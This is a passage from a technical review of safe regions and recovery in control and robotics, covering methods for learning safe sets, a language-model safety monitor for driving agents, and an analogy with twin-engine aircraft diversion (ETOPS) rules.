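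Naming a region in advance also carries a risk, because the algorithm assumes the seed is safe without checking it. If the plain turns out to be soft, the rover will discover this only after a descent it cannot reverse. If it could cross the ground in both directions, it could test the edge of the plain and turn back.

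## Learning safe regions from data

Robots often work in places nobody knows well enough to specify safe regions in advance. Designers can then try to learn the regions from data. The data may be records of failures, past successes or experts at work, or the huge collections of text and images used to train vision and language models. All four sources lead to mistakes, and when a robot may recover to any of several regions, wrongly adding a region is more dangerous than missing one.

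### Learning from failures

A crash shows that one action in one state was bad, but not how much earlier the crash became unavoidable. Heim and colleagues work backwards from the crash to find that point. They define a safety measure $\Lambda(s)$ as the number of actions in state $s$ that keep the system in the viability kernel, or their volume if actions are continuous. In their five-state spaceship example, $\Lambda$ is 1 in state 3, where only one thruster setting avoids a crash, and 0 in state 4.

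The algorithm starts without knowing the dynamics. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it records

$$\hat\Lambda_Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the system failed,}\\ \hat\Lambda(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every action in state 4 ends in a crash, so once the algorithm has tried them all, it sets $\hat\Lambda(4)$ to 0. Any action that leads to state 4 then also gets a 0. Heim and colleagues prove that, with unlimited random sampling, the algorithm eventually assigns 0 to every doomed state. A system in a doomed state can never visit the same state twice, because it could then repeat the loop forever without failing. It must therefore fail within as many steps as there are doomed states.

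The estimates have to start too high, because the algorithm may never correct the estimate for a viable action if it starts at zero. But a robot that acted on them would crash often. The algorithm therefore uses an optimistic set of actions to update its estimates and a smaller, cautious set to choose what to do. In a continuous version of the spaceship, the result was close to the true kernel after 250 trials, about 20 of which ended in failure. For a simulated running robot, modelled as a mass on a springy leg, it took 500 trials, with about 40 failures. Many failures occurred along one edge of the viable set, where the measure drops abruptly although the algorithm assumes it is smooth.

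Heim and colleagues recommend the method for machines whose failures are worth avoiding but not critical, because it gives no guarantee until it has converged. It would suit a small legged robot, which can fall 40 times, but not a Mars rover.

Massiani and colleagues penalise failure in the reward and prove that a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe. Their proof concerns the exact value function and leaves approximation errors aside. These errors can matter because learning algorithms usually discount the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 1,000 for a failure 500 steps away counts for only about 6.6 now, so a small error in the learned values can hide it.

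### Learning from recordings

A robot can avoid further failures during training by learning only from recorded data. The method that Wang and Zhang call Monotone Viability Learning runs the deletion algorithm on recordings, with a neural network in place of the list of states. Round $k$ works as follows:

1. Label each recorded move 1 if it broke no constraint and ended in a state that the previous round kept, and 0 otherwise.
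2. Train a network to estimate, for each state, the share of recorded moves with label 1.
3. Correct the estimates using recorded runs that the network did not see in training.
4. Keep the states whose estimated share is at least 10%.

The labels are always 0 or 1, no matter how far ahead the danger is, so they do not fade as discounted penalties do. The threshold is low because a state is viable if even one action works, and the people or programs that produced the recordings may rarely have chosen that action. The method also keeps any recorded state that was followed by $k$ safe moves, regardless of the network's estimate. In the paper's tests, costs rose and rewards fell without this protection.

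Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed past a round obstacle. They compared the learned sets with a kernel computed on a grid. In the table, overlap is the number of states that both sets contain, divided by the number that at least one contains.

| Method | Overlap with the grid result | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
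|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI, which needs a model of the car | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR, which uses discounted values | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The new method has the best overlap, but the third column matters most for an agent that may go anywhere in the set. FISOR labelled one in 18 safe states unsafe, and the share of unsafe states it labelled safe rounds to 0.00.

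The agent takes its usual action if two other networks each estimate at least a 99% chance that it will lead safely to a kept state. Otherwise, it picks whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost. The method stayed within the cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, with average costs of 3% to 4% of the limit. Another method, GSCO, also met every limit but earned less reward on average. The stated aim was no violations, but a few remained on most tasks.

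The proof that the learned set contains no doomed states assumes that each move has only one possible outcome. Suppose a state has only one action, which fails half the time. Half its recorded moves then have label 1, so the state passes the 10% threshold. The 99% check on actions would reject the move, but by then the agent is already in the state and has no other action.

The method also estimates the viability kernel rather than the recoverable set, so its result may include states like f and g in the ten-state example. The fallback action has no particular destination. To use the method for the relaxed rule, a designer would still have to identify regions within the learned set and find a policy for staying in each.

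### Treating uncertain states as unsafe

A learned model can be wrong about states that its training data do not cover. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) keep the robot out of such states. They train several models of the robot's dynamics on the same data. Where the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the safety filter treats those states as failures.

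The filter learns entirely inside the models, where a crash does no harm. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that stays acceptable and certain, and a large penalty for the first step that does not. The robot then explores the real environment under the filter. The new data bring the models into agreement over a larger area, so the next filter can be less strict.

At each state, the filter sets one boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. If a motor command lies between −1 and 1, for example, a filter output of 0.75 permits only commands of at least 0.5, and an output of 0.25 permits commands of at least −0.5. Training discourages large outputs, so the filter restricts the robot only where this helps avoid failure.

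In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart and a walking robot, the method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods. The filter assesses safety only over a limited time, because random disturbances of unlimited size will eventually make any controller fail. It is also safe only to the extent that the models are right where they agree, and models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

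### States from which the task once succeeded

A robot's past successes are the most direct evidence that it can recover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes algorithms that collect the states from which a robot has already completed its task. The robot may explore outside this set as long as it approximately maintains its ability to return, and the set grows as the robot succeeds from new states. The thesis proves guarantees for robots whose dynamics are random but known.

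When an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, each successful run that ends where the robot can stay is a safe region by itself. From any state in the run, the robot can repeat the recorded actions to reach the end, so the recording is also a recovery policy. The robot can therefore gain many safe regions without anyone specifying them. If the rover in the ten-state example has driven once from H to A and once from H to B, the two runs together contain H, a, b, c, A and B. These are the same six states as in the merged recoverable sets of the three separate regions.

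A single success is much weaker evidence when outcomes are random. Suppose the slide at e ended in A half the time and in a crater the other half. One lucky slide would put e in the set. Even 20 successes in 20 tries are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

Averaging successful runs to fill in the gaps between them is as risky as blending recovery actions. A completed task may also end somewhere the robot cannot stay, just as a racing car that crosses the finish line at full speed still needs room to stop. Successful runs can go out of date, for instance when someone parks a lorry on the route or the robot's battery ages.

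Thananjeyan's thesis also contains a method based on past failures. It uses the estimated probability of unsafe behaviour to learn a much larger set of states it treats as safe. The robot switches between its task and a recovery manoeuvre at the set's boundary. This gives the robot more room, but the method relies on the estimate in states where nobody has shown that the robot can recover.

### What demonstrations reveal

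People often find it easier to drive safely than to write down every hazard they avoid. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the hazards from their behaviour. The algorithm receives recordings of an expert and the reward the expert was pursuing. It trains a policy to earn as much of that reward as possible, then compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's. If the policy earns more reward by taking a short cut that the expert never takes, the algorithm infers a constraint that forbids the short cut. It then trains a new policy under this constraint and repeats the process.

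One might expect the result to be a map of the obstacles. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that it is generally a map of the states from which the expert could no longer avoid an obstacle. (A *backward reachable tube* is the set of such doomed states, including the failures themselves.)

A careful expert never enters a doomed state, because failure would follow. An expert who avoids only the obstacles and one who avoids all the doomed states therefore behave identically, and no recording can tell them apart. Qadri and colleagues go on to prove that an idealised version of the algorithm finds exactly the doomed states. It scores each state by

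$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each policy visits the state. The unconstrained learner visits every state at least occasionally. The expert never visits a doomed one, so the score there is infinite. Everywhere else the score is finite, provided that the expert sometimes visits every state that is not doomed.

Real experts do not visit every safe place, so the algorithm can mistake an unvisited one for a forbidden one. Qadri and colleagues tested it on about 200 demonstrations by simulated cars driving round a circular obstacle. One car was agile, able to change its speed and heading quickly, and the other was sluggish. The learned sets resembled the doomed states computed on a grid of eight million points, and were larger for the sluggish car. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to places the demonstrations covered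 poorly. For the agile car, the doomed states were almost the same as the obstacle. They think this explains why earlier work, which often used agile systems, took the learned set to be the obstacle.

The result therefore depends on the demonstrator's machine as well as on the hazards. A car that brakes at rate $b$ cannot avoid hitting a wall at distance $d$ if its speed $v$ satisfies $v^2>2bd$. Suppose the demonstrator's car brakes at 0.5 and the learner's at 1. At a distance of 8, the learned speed limit is about 2.8, which is safe but overcautious because the learner's car could stop in time from a speed of 4.

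If the demonstrator has better brakes than the learner, the danger depends on how the learner uses the result. A car that brakes at 0.5 and treats a speed of 4 at distance 8 as safe will hit the wall. It will brake early enough if it plans far enough ahead to stay out of the demonstrator's doomed states for good. If the slower machine can do only what the faster one can, any state that is doomed for the faster machine is also doomed for the slower one. Planning to avoid those states therefore doesn't make the slower machine too cautious, although Qadri and colleagues write that it can.

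Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the obstacles themselves by collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned sets forbid. In the braking example, adding a machine with better brakes than the rest brings the result closer to the wall itself.

Demonstrators' rules can carry over into the learned constraint, just as their brakes can. If all the recorded rovers had orders to return to the plateau, none would have driven down the one-way slope to the sunlit plain. An algorithm given only their goal of collecting rock samples would then classify the plain as dangerous, and the learned constraint would reproduce the strict rule that the designer wanted to relax.

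### Places that a vision model proposes

A model trained on images and text from the internet can recognise a flat roof in a city a drone has never visited. FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, uses this ability to find places for a drone to land. An engineer writes a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The vision-language model Molmo marks matching points in the camera image, and a depth sensor converts them into positions in space.

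Molmo sometimes marks bad places, such as next to people or cars, so FORTRESS checks each marked point separately. A language model lists possible dangers in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". Another model converts these phrases and descriptions of the objects near each point into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. FORTRESS rejects a point if its description is unusually close to one of the listed dangers. In one test, it accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder, though its records contained no such accident.

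The designers calibrate the threshold for "unusually close" on descriptions of scenes that the robot has handled safely. For each danger, they set it so that at most a chosen share of these scenes would trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calibration includes no dangerous scenes. The table gives the results for the best of three embedding models on each set of scenes.

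| Scenes | Best embedding model | Dangerous scenes flagged | Safe scenes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats, invented descriptions | Voyage AI | 97% | 97% |
| Road vehicles, invented descriptions | OpenAI | 83% | 98% |
| Legged robot in a real room under construction | Qwen2 | 82% | 98% |

A different model did best each time. The OpenAI model, which did best on road vehicles, flagged only 51% of the dangerous scenes in the real room. A designer who could not test on dangerous scenes beforehand would not know which model to choose.

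The paper ranks methods by the average of the two percentages, which treats both errors as equally bad. On that measure, Qwen2 beat the reasoning model o4-mini in the real room by 90% to 85%. But o4-mini flagged every dangerous scene there and accepted 70% of the safe ones. A drone with several roofs to choose from can reject some safe ones and still have somewhere to land, so o4-mini's errors would suit it better. However, o4-mini took 2.7 seconds per answer, while FORTRESS's check takes about 0.01 seconds.

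Molmo takes 5.8 seconds to mark the points, which it does before any alarm, and planning a path afterwards takes about 1.3 seconds. In a simulated city, FORTRESS found safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time, and in the remaining cases every roof had a hazard on it. An adapted version of AESOP, which ignored such hazards, planned landings near a fire engine and a rooftop party. Another method kept 4 metres away from every object and often found no plan. A real drone landed on a model roof garden after rejecting roofs with a fire, building work and parked cars.

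FORTRESS's proof of safe arrival assumes that the drone can remain in a small ball around the chosen point. Neither Molmo nor the embedding check tests this assumption. For example, a roof can look flat and empty but be too weak to hold the drone.

### Steering a language model back to safety

Language models can also be agents that need to recover. Most of their safety systems block any output classified as harmful. Blocking is also a recovery policy, but it works only if doing nothing is safe. A moving car, for example, will crash if the language model driving it refuses to steer.

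In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained ReGuard, a small language model that replaces an agent's dangerous actions with better ones. ReGuard reads a text description of the situation and estimates, for each possible action, the smallest safety margin that will follow. If the estimate for the agent's action is negative, ReGuard picks the action with the highest estimate instead. It learned to make these estimates from outcomes in simulators, such as a collision or an overspent budget.

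In one test, the models had to steer a car past two obstacles. The top row of the table shows a comparison system that received the car's exact position instead of a text description.

| System choosing the steering | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison system with exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

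ReGuard's errors are more informative than its comparison with the general models, because ReGuard had trained on this task and they had not, and models have improved greatly since then. Of the actions after which its recovery policy failed, ReGuard had marked only 56% as unsafe. It therefore overestimates its ability to recover, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. The car drives at constant speed and cannot stop, so the goal is a finish line rather than a place where it could stay.

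Pandya and colleagues also retrained LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, to detect actions that would cause an immediate crash. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the classifier flagged danger when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard trains its monitor and recovery policy together, so the monitor intervenes while the policy can still prevent a crash.

In a test of advice, ReGuard wrote sentences to a simulated driver, itself a language model. Training a model only for safety can make it write gibberish, so each word's score combined the original model's score $Q_b$ with the safety estimate $Q$:

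$$\text{score}=Q_b+\beta\,Q .$$

The original scores were around 20 to 30 and the safety estimates around 0.5 to 1, so Pandya and colleagues set $\beta$ to 38 to make the two comparable. They also told ReGuard which way to steer, so the test measured only how well it persuaded the driver. The driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs alone and in 64.2% when ReGuard gave advice at 62.1% of the steps. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, ReGuard put its suggestion in capital letters.

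In an online shop, ReGuard could remove up to five items to bring a basket under 50 dollars before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, and ReGuard's model before training succeeded from five, but eight cases are too few to rank the systems. A basket under budget at checkout is a safe region because nothing more can go wrong with the purchase.

### Why one false region matters so much

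Suppose a learning system has certified 20 regions, and each certificate is wrong with independent probability 1%. The chance that at least one region is false is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18 .$$

| Certified regions | At least one is false | At least two are false | Error rate per region that keeps the first risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% | 0.05% |
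| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 0.01% |

When an agent may recover to any of 20 regions, the other 19 do not correct the mistake of drawing one too large. If the agent had to stay inside all 20 at once, the mistake would often be harmless because the other 19 would still restrict the agent. A filter that uses the largest of several barrier functions has the same problem, since it follows whichever one is most overestimated.

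The error also spreads to the states around the false region. In the ten-state example, suppose a network wrongly certifies d, from which the rover can only drive to its destruction. The filter would then let a rover at c drive to d instead of to B.

The risk of relying on a false region, one wrongly classed as safe, depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that picks one of the 20 regions at random has a 1% chance of relying on a false one. If it prefers a false region whenever there is one, the chance is 18%. An optimising agent may well come close to 18%, because the mistake that makes a region false can also make it attractive. If a network fails to detect a wall, it overestimates the room to manoeuvre, and an agent that prefers more room will favour that region. Similarly, a crater may still be full of valuable rock samples because no rover has returned from it.

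Choosing the site with the largest estimated clearance tends to overestimate its clearance, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose 20 landing sites all have a true clearance of 1 metre, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a metre. The largest estimate will be about 1.93 metres on average, and almost half of that is error.

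Keeping two regions within reach reduces the risk, because the agent is then without a true region only if both are false. The probability that at least two of the 20 are false is 1.7%. As with regions that may be closed, the second region helps only if the errors are largely independent and the agent discovers a mistake in time to change course.

### Checking what was learned

Calibration on held-out cases can measure how often the certificates are wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong requires inspecting 299 certified regions and finding no mistakes. With 20 regions, the rate must be below 0.05%, which requires about 6,000 inspections without a mistake. The inspected regions should be ones the agent chose, because an average over all certified regions would not show the effect of selection. A designer could set aside a few hundred scenes, let the agent choose a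 region in each, and check only the chosen regions.

Wang and Zhang's method includes a correction step that uses held-out data, and average costs rose when they left it out. Pandya and colleagues give no guarantee for ReGuard but suggest adding one later by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold so that a chosen error rate holds for new cases of the same kind. An optimising agent tends to seek out cases of a different kind, for which the error rate may be higher.

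Safety margins help if the errors are small compared with the margin. On the real drone, FORTRESS kept 1.5 metres away from dangers and required another half metre around any landing point. A larger margin allows for an inaccurate position or path, but it does not help if the system fails to recognise a fire.

Heim and colleagues propose keeping the system in states with more than $\lambda$ viable actions as a margin. They write that the system can stay in such states indefinitely, but their definition does not ensure this. For example, a state may have ten viable actions that all lead to a state with only one viable action. The designer would have to check that the states with more than $\lambda$ viable actions form a control-invariant set.

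If the dynamics are known, the designer can make that check by running the deletion algorithm on the learned region. Whatever remains is control-invariant. If the learned region is {d}, the first round deletes d, because its only move leads out of the region. If the learned region is {f, g}, both states remain, and the designer has found a new safe region. The algorithm examines only the states in the proposed region, so the check can be practical even when computing the whole viability kernel is not. For continuous systems, a Lyapunov function can be used to make the same check.

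Another option is to check safety while the machine is running. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a learned controller surrounded by switching logic. A fast calculation finds all the states the machine could reach in the near future, and a safety controller takes over if any of them is unsafe. This method still requires a safe region where the safety controller can take the machine.

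These checks prove that the agent can stay in a region, assuming that the model and the list of acceptable states are correct. If a camera system mistakes a burning roof for an empty one, a valid proof that a drone can stay there does not show that the roof is safe. For regions identified from camera images, the designer also needs evidence that the identification is correct, for instance from a second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, or from a person who checks the image before the drone treats the roof as safe.

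## How much freedom several regions add, and what is given up

Each extra safe region takes work to certify, and the claim that it is safe can turn out to be false. A designer therefore needs to know how much freedom the region adds, which depends on how freedom is measured.

### Three measures

One measure of freedom is the size of the recoverable set, counted in states or, for a continuous system, in volume. Another is the number of actions permitted in each state, which are those certain to lead to a recoverable state. A third is the reward that the best permitted policy earns on its task.

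Suppose the rover in the ten-state example starts at H and can collect rock samples worth 4 at A and 10 at B. The ten states have 16 moves in all.

| Safe regions | Recoverable states | Permitted moves | Best reward from H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| H, A | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| H, A, B | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| H, A, B, {f, g} | 9 | 14 | 10 |

Adding a region never lowers any of the three, because the rover may still do everything it could do before, but it can raise some without raising the others. Naming {f, g} as a safe region adds two states and three moves but no reward, since there is nothing to collect there.

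The number of states is the easiest measure of freedom to compute, but it is also the most easily inflated. Recording fuel in finer units, for example, multiplies the number of states without giving the agent anything new to do, so it helps to weight each state by how much the task needs it. Measuring freedom by reward avoids this problem, but the reward must be recalculated whenever the task changes.

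A safety filter can allow fewer actions than the rule does, because it may enforce only one recovery policy's constraint at a time. Kim and colleagues included the nominal controller in their policy library partly for this reason. If the nominal plan stays acceptable for the whole simulated period, the filter can select it as the fallback and leave the nominal action unchanged.

### The ceiling, and regions that add nothing

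The recoverable set stays inside the viability kernel no matter how many regions the designer names. In the ten-state example, the kernel has nine states, and the recoverable set in the last row of the table includes all nine.

H adds no states to the recoverable set in that row. The rover can drive from H to A through a and b, so any state that can reach H can also reach A. With only A, B and {f, g}, the set still has nine states. None of these three regions can be removed without shrinking the set, because the rover cannot leave any of them.

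In general, a new region adds no recoverable states if the agent can already get from every state in it to an existing region through acceptable states, because an agent that reaches the new region can then continue to an existing one. The designer can check this easily by running the growth algorithm on the existing regions and seeing whether the result contains the new one. A redundant region may still be useful as a spare or because it is closer.

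### Diminishing returns

Suppose first that every action has one definite outcome. Let $R_i$ be the *basin* of region $K_i$, the states from which the agent can reach $K_i$ through acceptable states. Any successful recovery ends in some particular region, so the recoverable set for a list $S$ of regions is the union of their basins:

$$R(S)=\bigcup_{i\in S}R_i .$$

Adding region $j$ therefore gains the states in $R_j$ that $R(S)$ does not yet contain. If $T$ is a longer list that includes all of $S$, then $R(T)$ contains $R(S)$, and so

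$$|R_j\setminus R(T)|\ \le\ |R_j\setminus R(S)| .$$

Adding a region to the longer list never gains more than adding it to the shorter one. This property, called *submodularity*, still holds if states have different weights.

Submodularity makes a simple way of choosing regions fairly reliable. Suppose a designer can afford to certify $m$ regions from a list of candidates, and the best choice would cover $C$ states. The *greedy* method picks the region with the largest basin, then whichever adds most to it, and so on. If the regions picked so far cover $F$ states, the best $m$ regions together cover at least $C-F$ more. One of them must therefore add at least $(C-F)/m$, and the greedy pick adds at least as much. Each pick thus reduces the shortfall to at most $1-1/m$ of what it was. After $m$ picks,

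$$F\ \ge\ \Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1m\big)^m\Big)\,C\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\,C\ \approx\ 0.63\,C .$$

For two regions, the greedy method is guaranteed to cover at least 75% as many states as the best pair. Suppose a northern and a southern shelter have separate basins of 10 states each, and a middle shelter has a basin of 11, made up of its own state and five from each of the others. The greedy method picks the middle shelter first and then gains five more states, for a total of 16. The best pair, north and south, covers 20.

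### Why one well-chosen region can be enough

The gain in reward is more limited than the gain in states. If outcomes are certain and recovery can take as long as it needs, an agent that can recover to any region on a list earns no more reward than one that must recover to the best single region on it.

This is because the list of safe regions the agent can still reach never grows during a run that the relaxed rule permits. Any region within reach after a step was also within reach before it. The rule also requires the list to contain at least one region at every moment. Since the designer named only finitely many regions, at least one must stay on the list for the whole run. The agent could therefore have made the same run with that region as its only safe region.

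In the table, the reward of 10 needs only B. The strict rule fails on this task because it names the start rather than the place where the rover should finish. With a list, the designer doesn't have to know the best finish in advance, which is useful if the task may change.

The argument fails if outcomes are random, if the agent discovers hazards on the way, or if recovery has a time limit. With a time limit, a region that was out of reach can become reachable as the agent approaches it. For example, a drone crossing a wide field can start within two minutes of one landing site and finish within two minutes of another, without staying that close to either for the whole flight.

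### How chance reverses the pattern

With random outcomes, merging the basins can leave out recoverable states such as e, and diminishing returns can fail. In the original ten-state example, adding B gains three states whether or not A is on the list. A variant of the example adds a second state with a slide like the one at e.

| Already named | States before adding B | States after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
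| H | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| H, A | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If only H is on the list, adding B makes b, c and B recoverable. If H and A are both on the list, b is already recoverable, and adding B makes c, B and both slides recoverable. Neither slide is recoverable until the designer has listed both of its possible endings.

The greedy guarantee fails too, and the loss can be large. Suppose 100 slides end in A or B at random, and the rover has no other way to reach either one. Two other candidates, C and D, have separate basins of five states each. A designer choosing two regions one at a time picks C and D, which cover 10 states, although A and B together would cover 102. A designer can avoid this mistake by running the growth algorithm on pairs of candidates, or on larger groups where an action has more than two possible endings. With 20 candidates there are 190 pairs. The same check is needed when disturbances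 are unknown.

### Measured gains

Few experiments measure coverage directly. Kim and colleagues measured it for a point robot moving at 2 metres per second near a round obstacle, with acceleration limited to 0.5 metres per second squared along each axis. This system has only four variables, so they could compute its viability kernel for comparison. They started simulations from positions on a one-metre grid and compared the filters under two fallbacks, stopping and accelerating sideways.

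Each fallback keeps the robot safe from some states where the other fails. At this speed the robot needs 4 metres to stop. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 2 metres. If the robot is 4.1 metres away and heading for the obstacle's centre, it can stop in time, but accelerating sideways would not quite clear the obstacle. If it is 3 metres away and heading for a point half a metre inside the edge, it cannot stop in time, but it can dodge. A filter that combined both fallbacks with a sideways move in the opposite direction and the nominal controller recovered the largest set in the comparison. The paper shows these sets only as a picture, so the share of the kernel that each one covers is unknown.

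Their driving test comes closer to measuring reward. For each filter, they looked for the highest target speed at which the car passed six fixed arrangements of obstacles on an icy road.

| Fallbacks available | Highest speed passed |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 2.75 m/s |
| One fixed lane change | 5.00 m/s |
| Braking, both lane changes and the nominal controller | 10.00 m/s, the highest tested |

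The first two rows show the best result for any single-fallback filter. The car at least doubled its speed with the full library, but it reached only 7.75 metres per second when the filter chose among the same four policies by least intervention. The car did not know about the ice or the distant obstacles in advance, so no single fallback chosen beforehand would have been adequate.

In the warehouse test, going from 4 flight directions to 8 prevented two failures in 100 runs, and going from 32 to 64 prevented three, so each added direction helped less when there were already more of them. The counts are too small to show precisely how the failure rate changes with the number of directions. No runs failed with 64 directions, but at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

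For the pendulum with the weak motor, Rabiee and Hoagg found that adding recovery policies enlarged the certified set, while simulating for longer did not. A longer simulation adds only states from which the same policy succeeds given more time, so it doesn't help where the policy breaks a constraint on the way.

The larger set depends more heavily on the motor. Gravity exerts its greatest torque when the pendulum is a quarter turn from upright, and the motor must supply two thirds of its maximum torque to hold it still there. The extra regions also let the satellite work closer to its limit. In the hospital test, part of the improvement came from having any rooms to enter at all. None of these experiments varied the number of regions while holding everything else fixed.

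### Twin-engine aircraft and diversion airports

Airlines have followed a rule of this kind for decades. If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails over the ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. US rules therefore kept such aircraft within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at their one-engine speed in still air, unless the regulator authorised more. The airports near the route are the safe regions, and the aircraft needs only one of them within range at any moment.

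The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relaxed the limit in steps. The dates below come from its 2007 rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*, which turned two decades of special permissions into general regulations. The last two columns are calculated for a flat map and a one-engine speed of 740 km/h.

| Permitted diversion time | From | Where it applied | Longest gap between airports on a straight route | Area around one airport, compared with 60 minutes |
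|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | Basic rule | Everywhere | 1,480 km | 1 |
| 75 min | 1977 | Caribbean | 1,850 km | 1.6 |
| 120 min | 1985 | Approved operators | 2,960 km | 4 |
| 180 min | 1988 | Approved operators | 4,440 km | 9 |
| 207 min | 2000 | North Pacific, in special conditions | 5,110 km | 11.9 |

The 120-minute limit opened the North Atlantic to twin-engine aircraft, as Chiles explains in *ETOPS Redefined* (2007). By the time of the 2007 rule, these aircraft could fly everywhere except the South Polar region, a small part of the South Pacific and, in some winter weather, the North Polar area. Worldwide, flights under these permissions rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, according to the FAA.

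This growth came from aircraft being able to rely on regions further away, much as a safety filter accepts more states when it simulates recovery for longer. It did not come from adding regions, and over the same decades the US military abandoned long-standing diversion airports such as Adak in the Aleutians and Wake Island.

Losing one airport can still close a route to some aircraft. Suppose three airports lie in a line, each 200 minutes' flight from the next. An aircraft flying between them is never more than 100 minutes from an airport, so a 120-minute limit is enough. If the middle airport closes, the midpoint of the route is 200 minutes from either end. An aircraft with a 180-minute limit can no longer fly the route, but one with a 207-minute limit can. The FAA allowed 207 minutes in such circumstances, when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight.

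Better engines justified the longer times. For 120 minutes, the FAA accepted about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, or one in 20,000 hours. For 180 minutes it wanted 0.02. In the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal behind the rule, the risk that both engines fail independently grows in proportion to

$$L\times D\times E^2,$$

where $L$ is the length of the route, $D$ the average distance to a diversion airport along it, and $E$ the rate of engine shutdowns. If $D$ grows by half and $E$ falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the risk on a route of the same length falls by about three quarters. The older method looked only at the point furthest from an airport. The new one also takes account of airports coming into and out of range during the flight.

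The expert group that drafted the proposal no longer saw independent engine failures as a reason to limit the distance at a rate of 0.01. It still advised two-engine aircraft to stay within 180 minutes where possible, because longer diversions carry more risk. The formula also leaves out failures with a common cause, such as one maintenance error repeated on both engines, and diversions for reasons other than engine failure. For example, a fire in the hold has to stay suppressed for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes, however reliable the engines are.

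Airlines can change their lists of diversion airports, which are their safe regions, more easily than their diversion time limits. Each airline's authorisation lists its diversion airports by name, and adding or removing one needs no further approval from the FAA's Air Transportation Division, according to the FAA's *N 8900.543* (2020). To get a longer diversion time, operators still had to demonstrate a record of reliability under the FAA rules in force in August 2026.

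### What the agent can lose

An aircraft that diverts can usually take off again after repairs, but an agent under the relaxed rule may be unable to return. The size of the recoverable set does not reflect this loss, because it counts the states the rule permits rather than those the agent can still reach. With H, A and B as safe regions, the ten-state rover loses options as it moves.

| Rover's position | Recoverable states still within reach |
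|---|---|
| H or a | 7 |
| b | 4 |
| c | 2 |
| A or B | 1 |

Under the strict rule, the rover has only two states, H and a, but it never loses either. Under the freer rule, it has fewer options than that once it has settled at A. If home is also where people repair the rover or collect its samples, the numbers may understate the loss.

A safe region also need not have any work for the agent to do. The definition requires only that the agent can stay there, so a bare ledge qualifies. An agent that values its task would avoid the ledge, but a false alarm could send it there. Suppose each step of work has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm. If the agent recovers by making a 20-step round trip to a charging station, false alarms take up about 2% of its time. If it instead slides onto a ledge it cannot leave, it stops working permanently after about 1,000 steps on average.

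Aviation rules treat what happens to passengers after a diversion as a separate problem from landing safely. The adopted text of the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* requires a passenger recovery plan for each diversion airport used on ETOPS flights beyond 180 minutes or on polar flights. An airport on a remote island may have a long enough runway but few beds for passengers.

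The agent can also drift from one safe region to the next with no way back. For example, 20 plateaus might each be approved as a safe region, with a one-way slope from each to the next. Every descent satisfies the relaxed rule because the next plateau is within reach. After 19 descents the agent is on the last plateau, and the people who approved the plateaus one by one may never have meant it to go there. Drift becomes more likely if the agent can add regions it has learned for itself, because the chain then has no fixed end.

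Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, show something similar in a simulation where a learning agent swings up a pole on a moving cart. One version of their filter only kept the system away from unsafe states. In effect, it treated the whole viability kernel as one safe region, which gives as much freedom as any list of regions can. Fewer than 1% of its training runs were unsafe, but the runs ended all over the state space, far from where the next one was supposed to start. Someone might have to bring a real robot back after each run.

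### Mutually reachable regions

The most direct remedy is to list only regions that the agent can travel between in both directions. The agent then never permanently loses access to any of them, and after a false alarm it only has to travel back.

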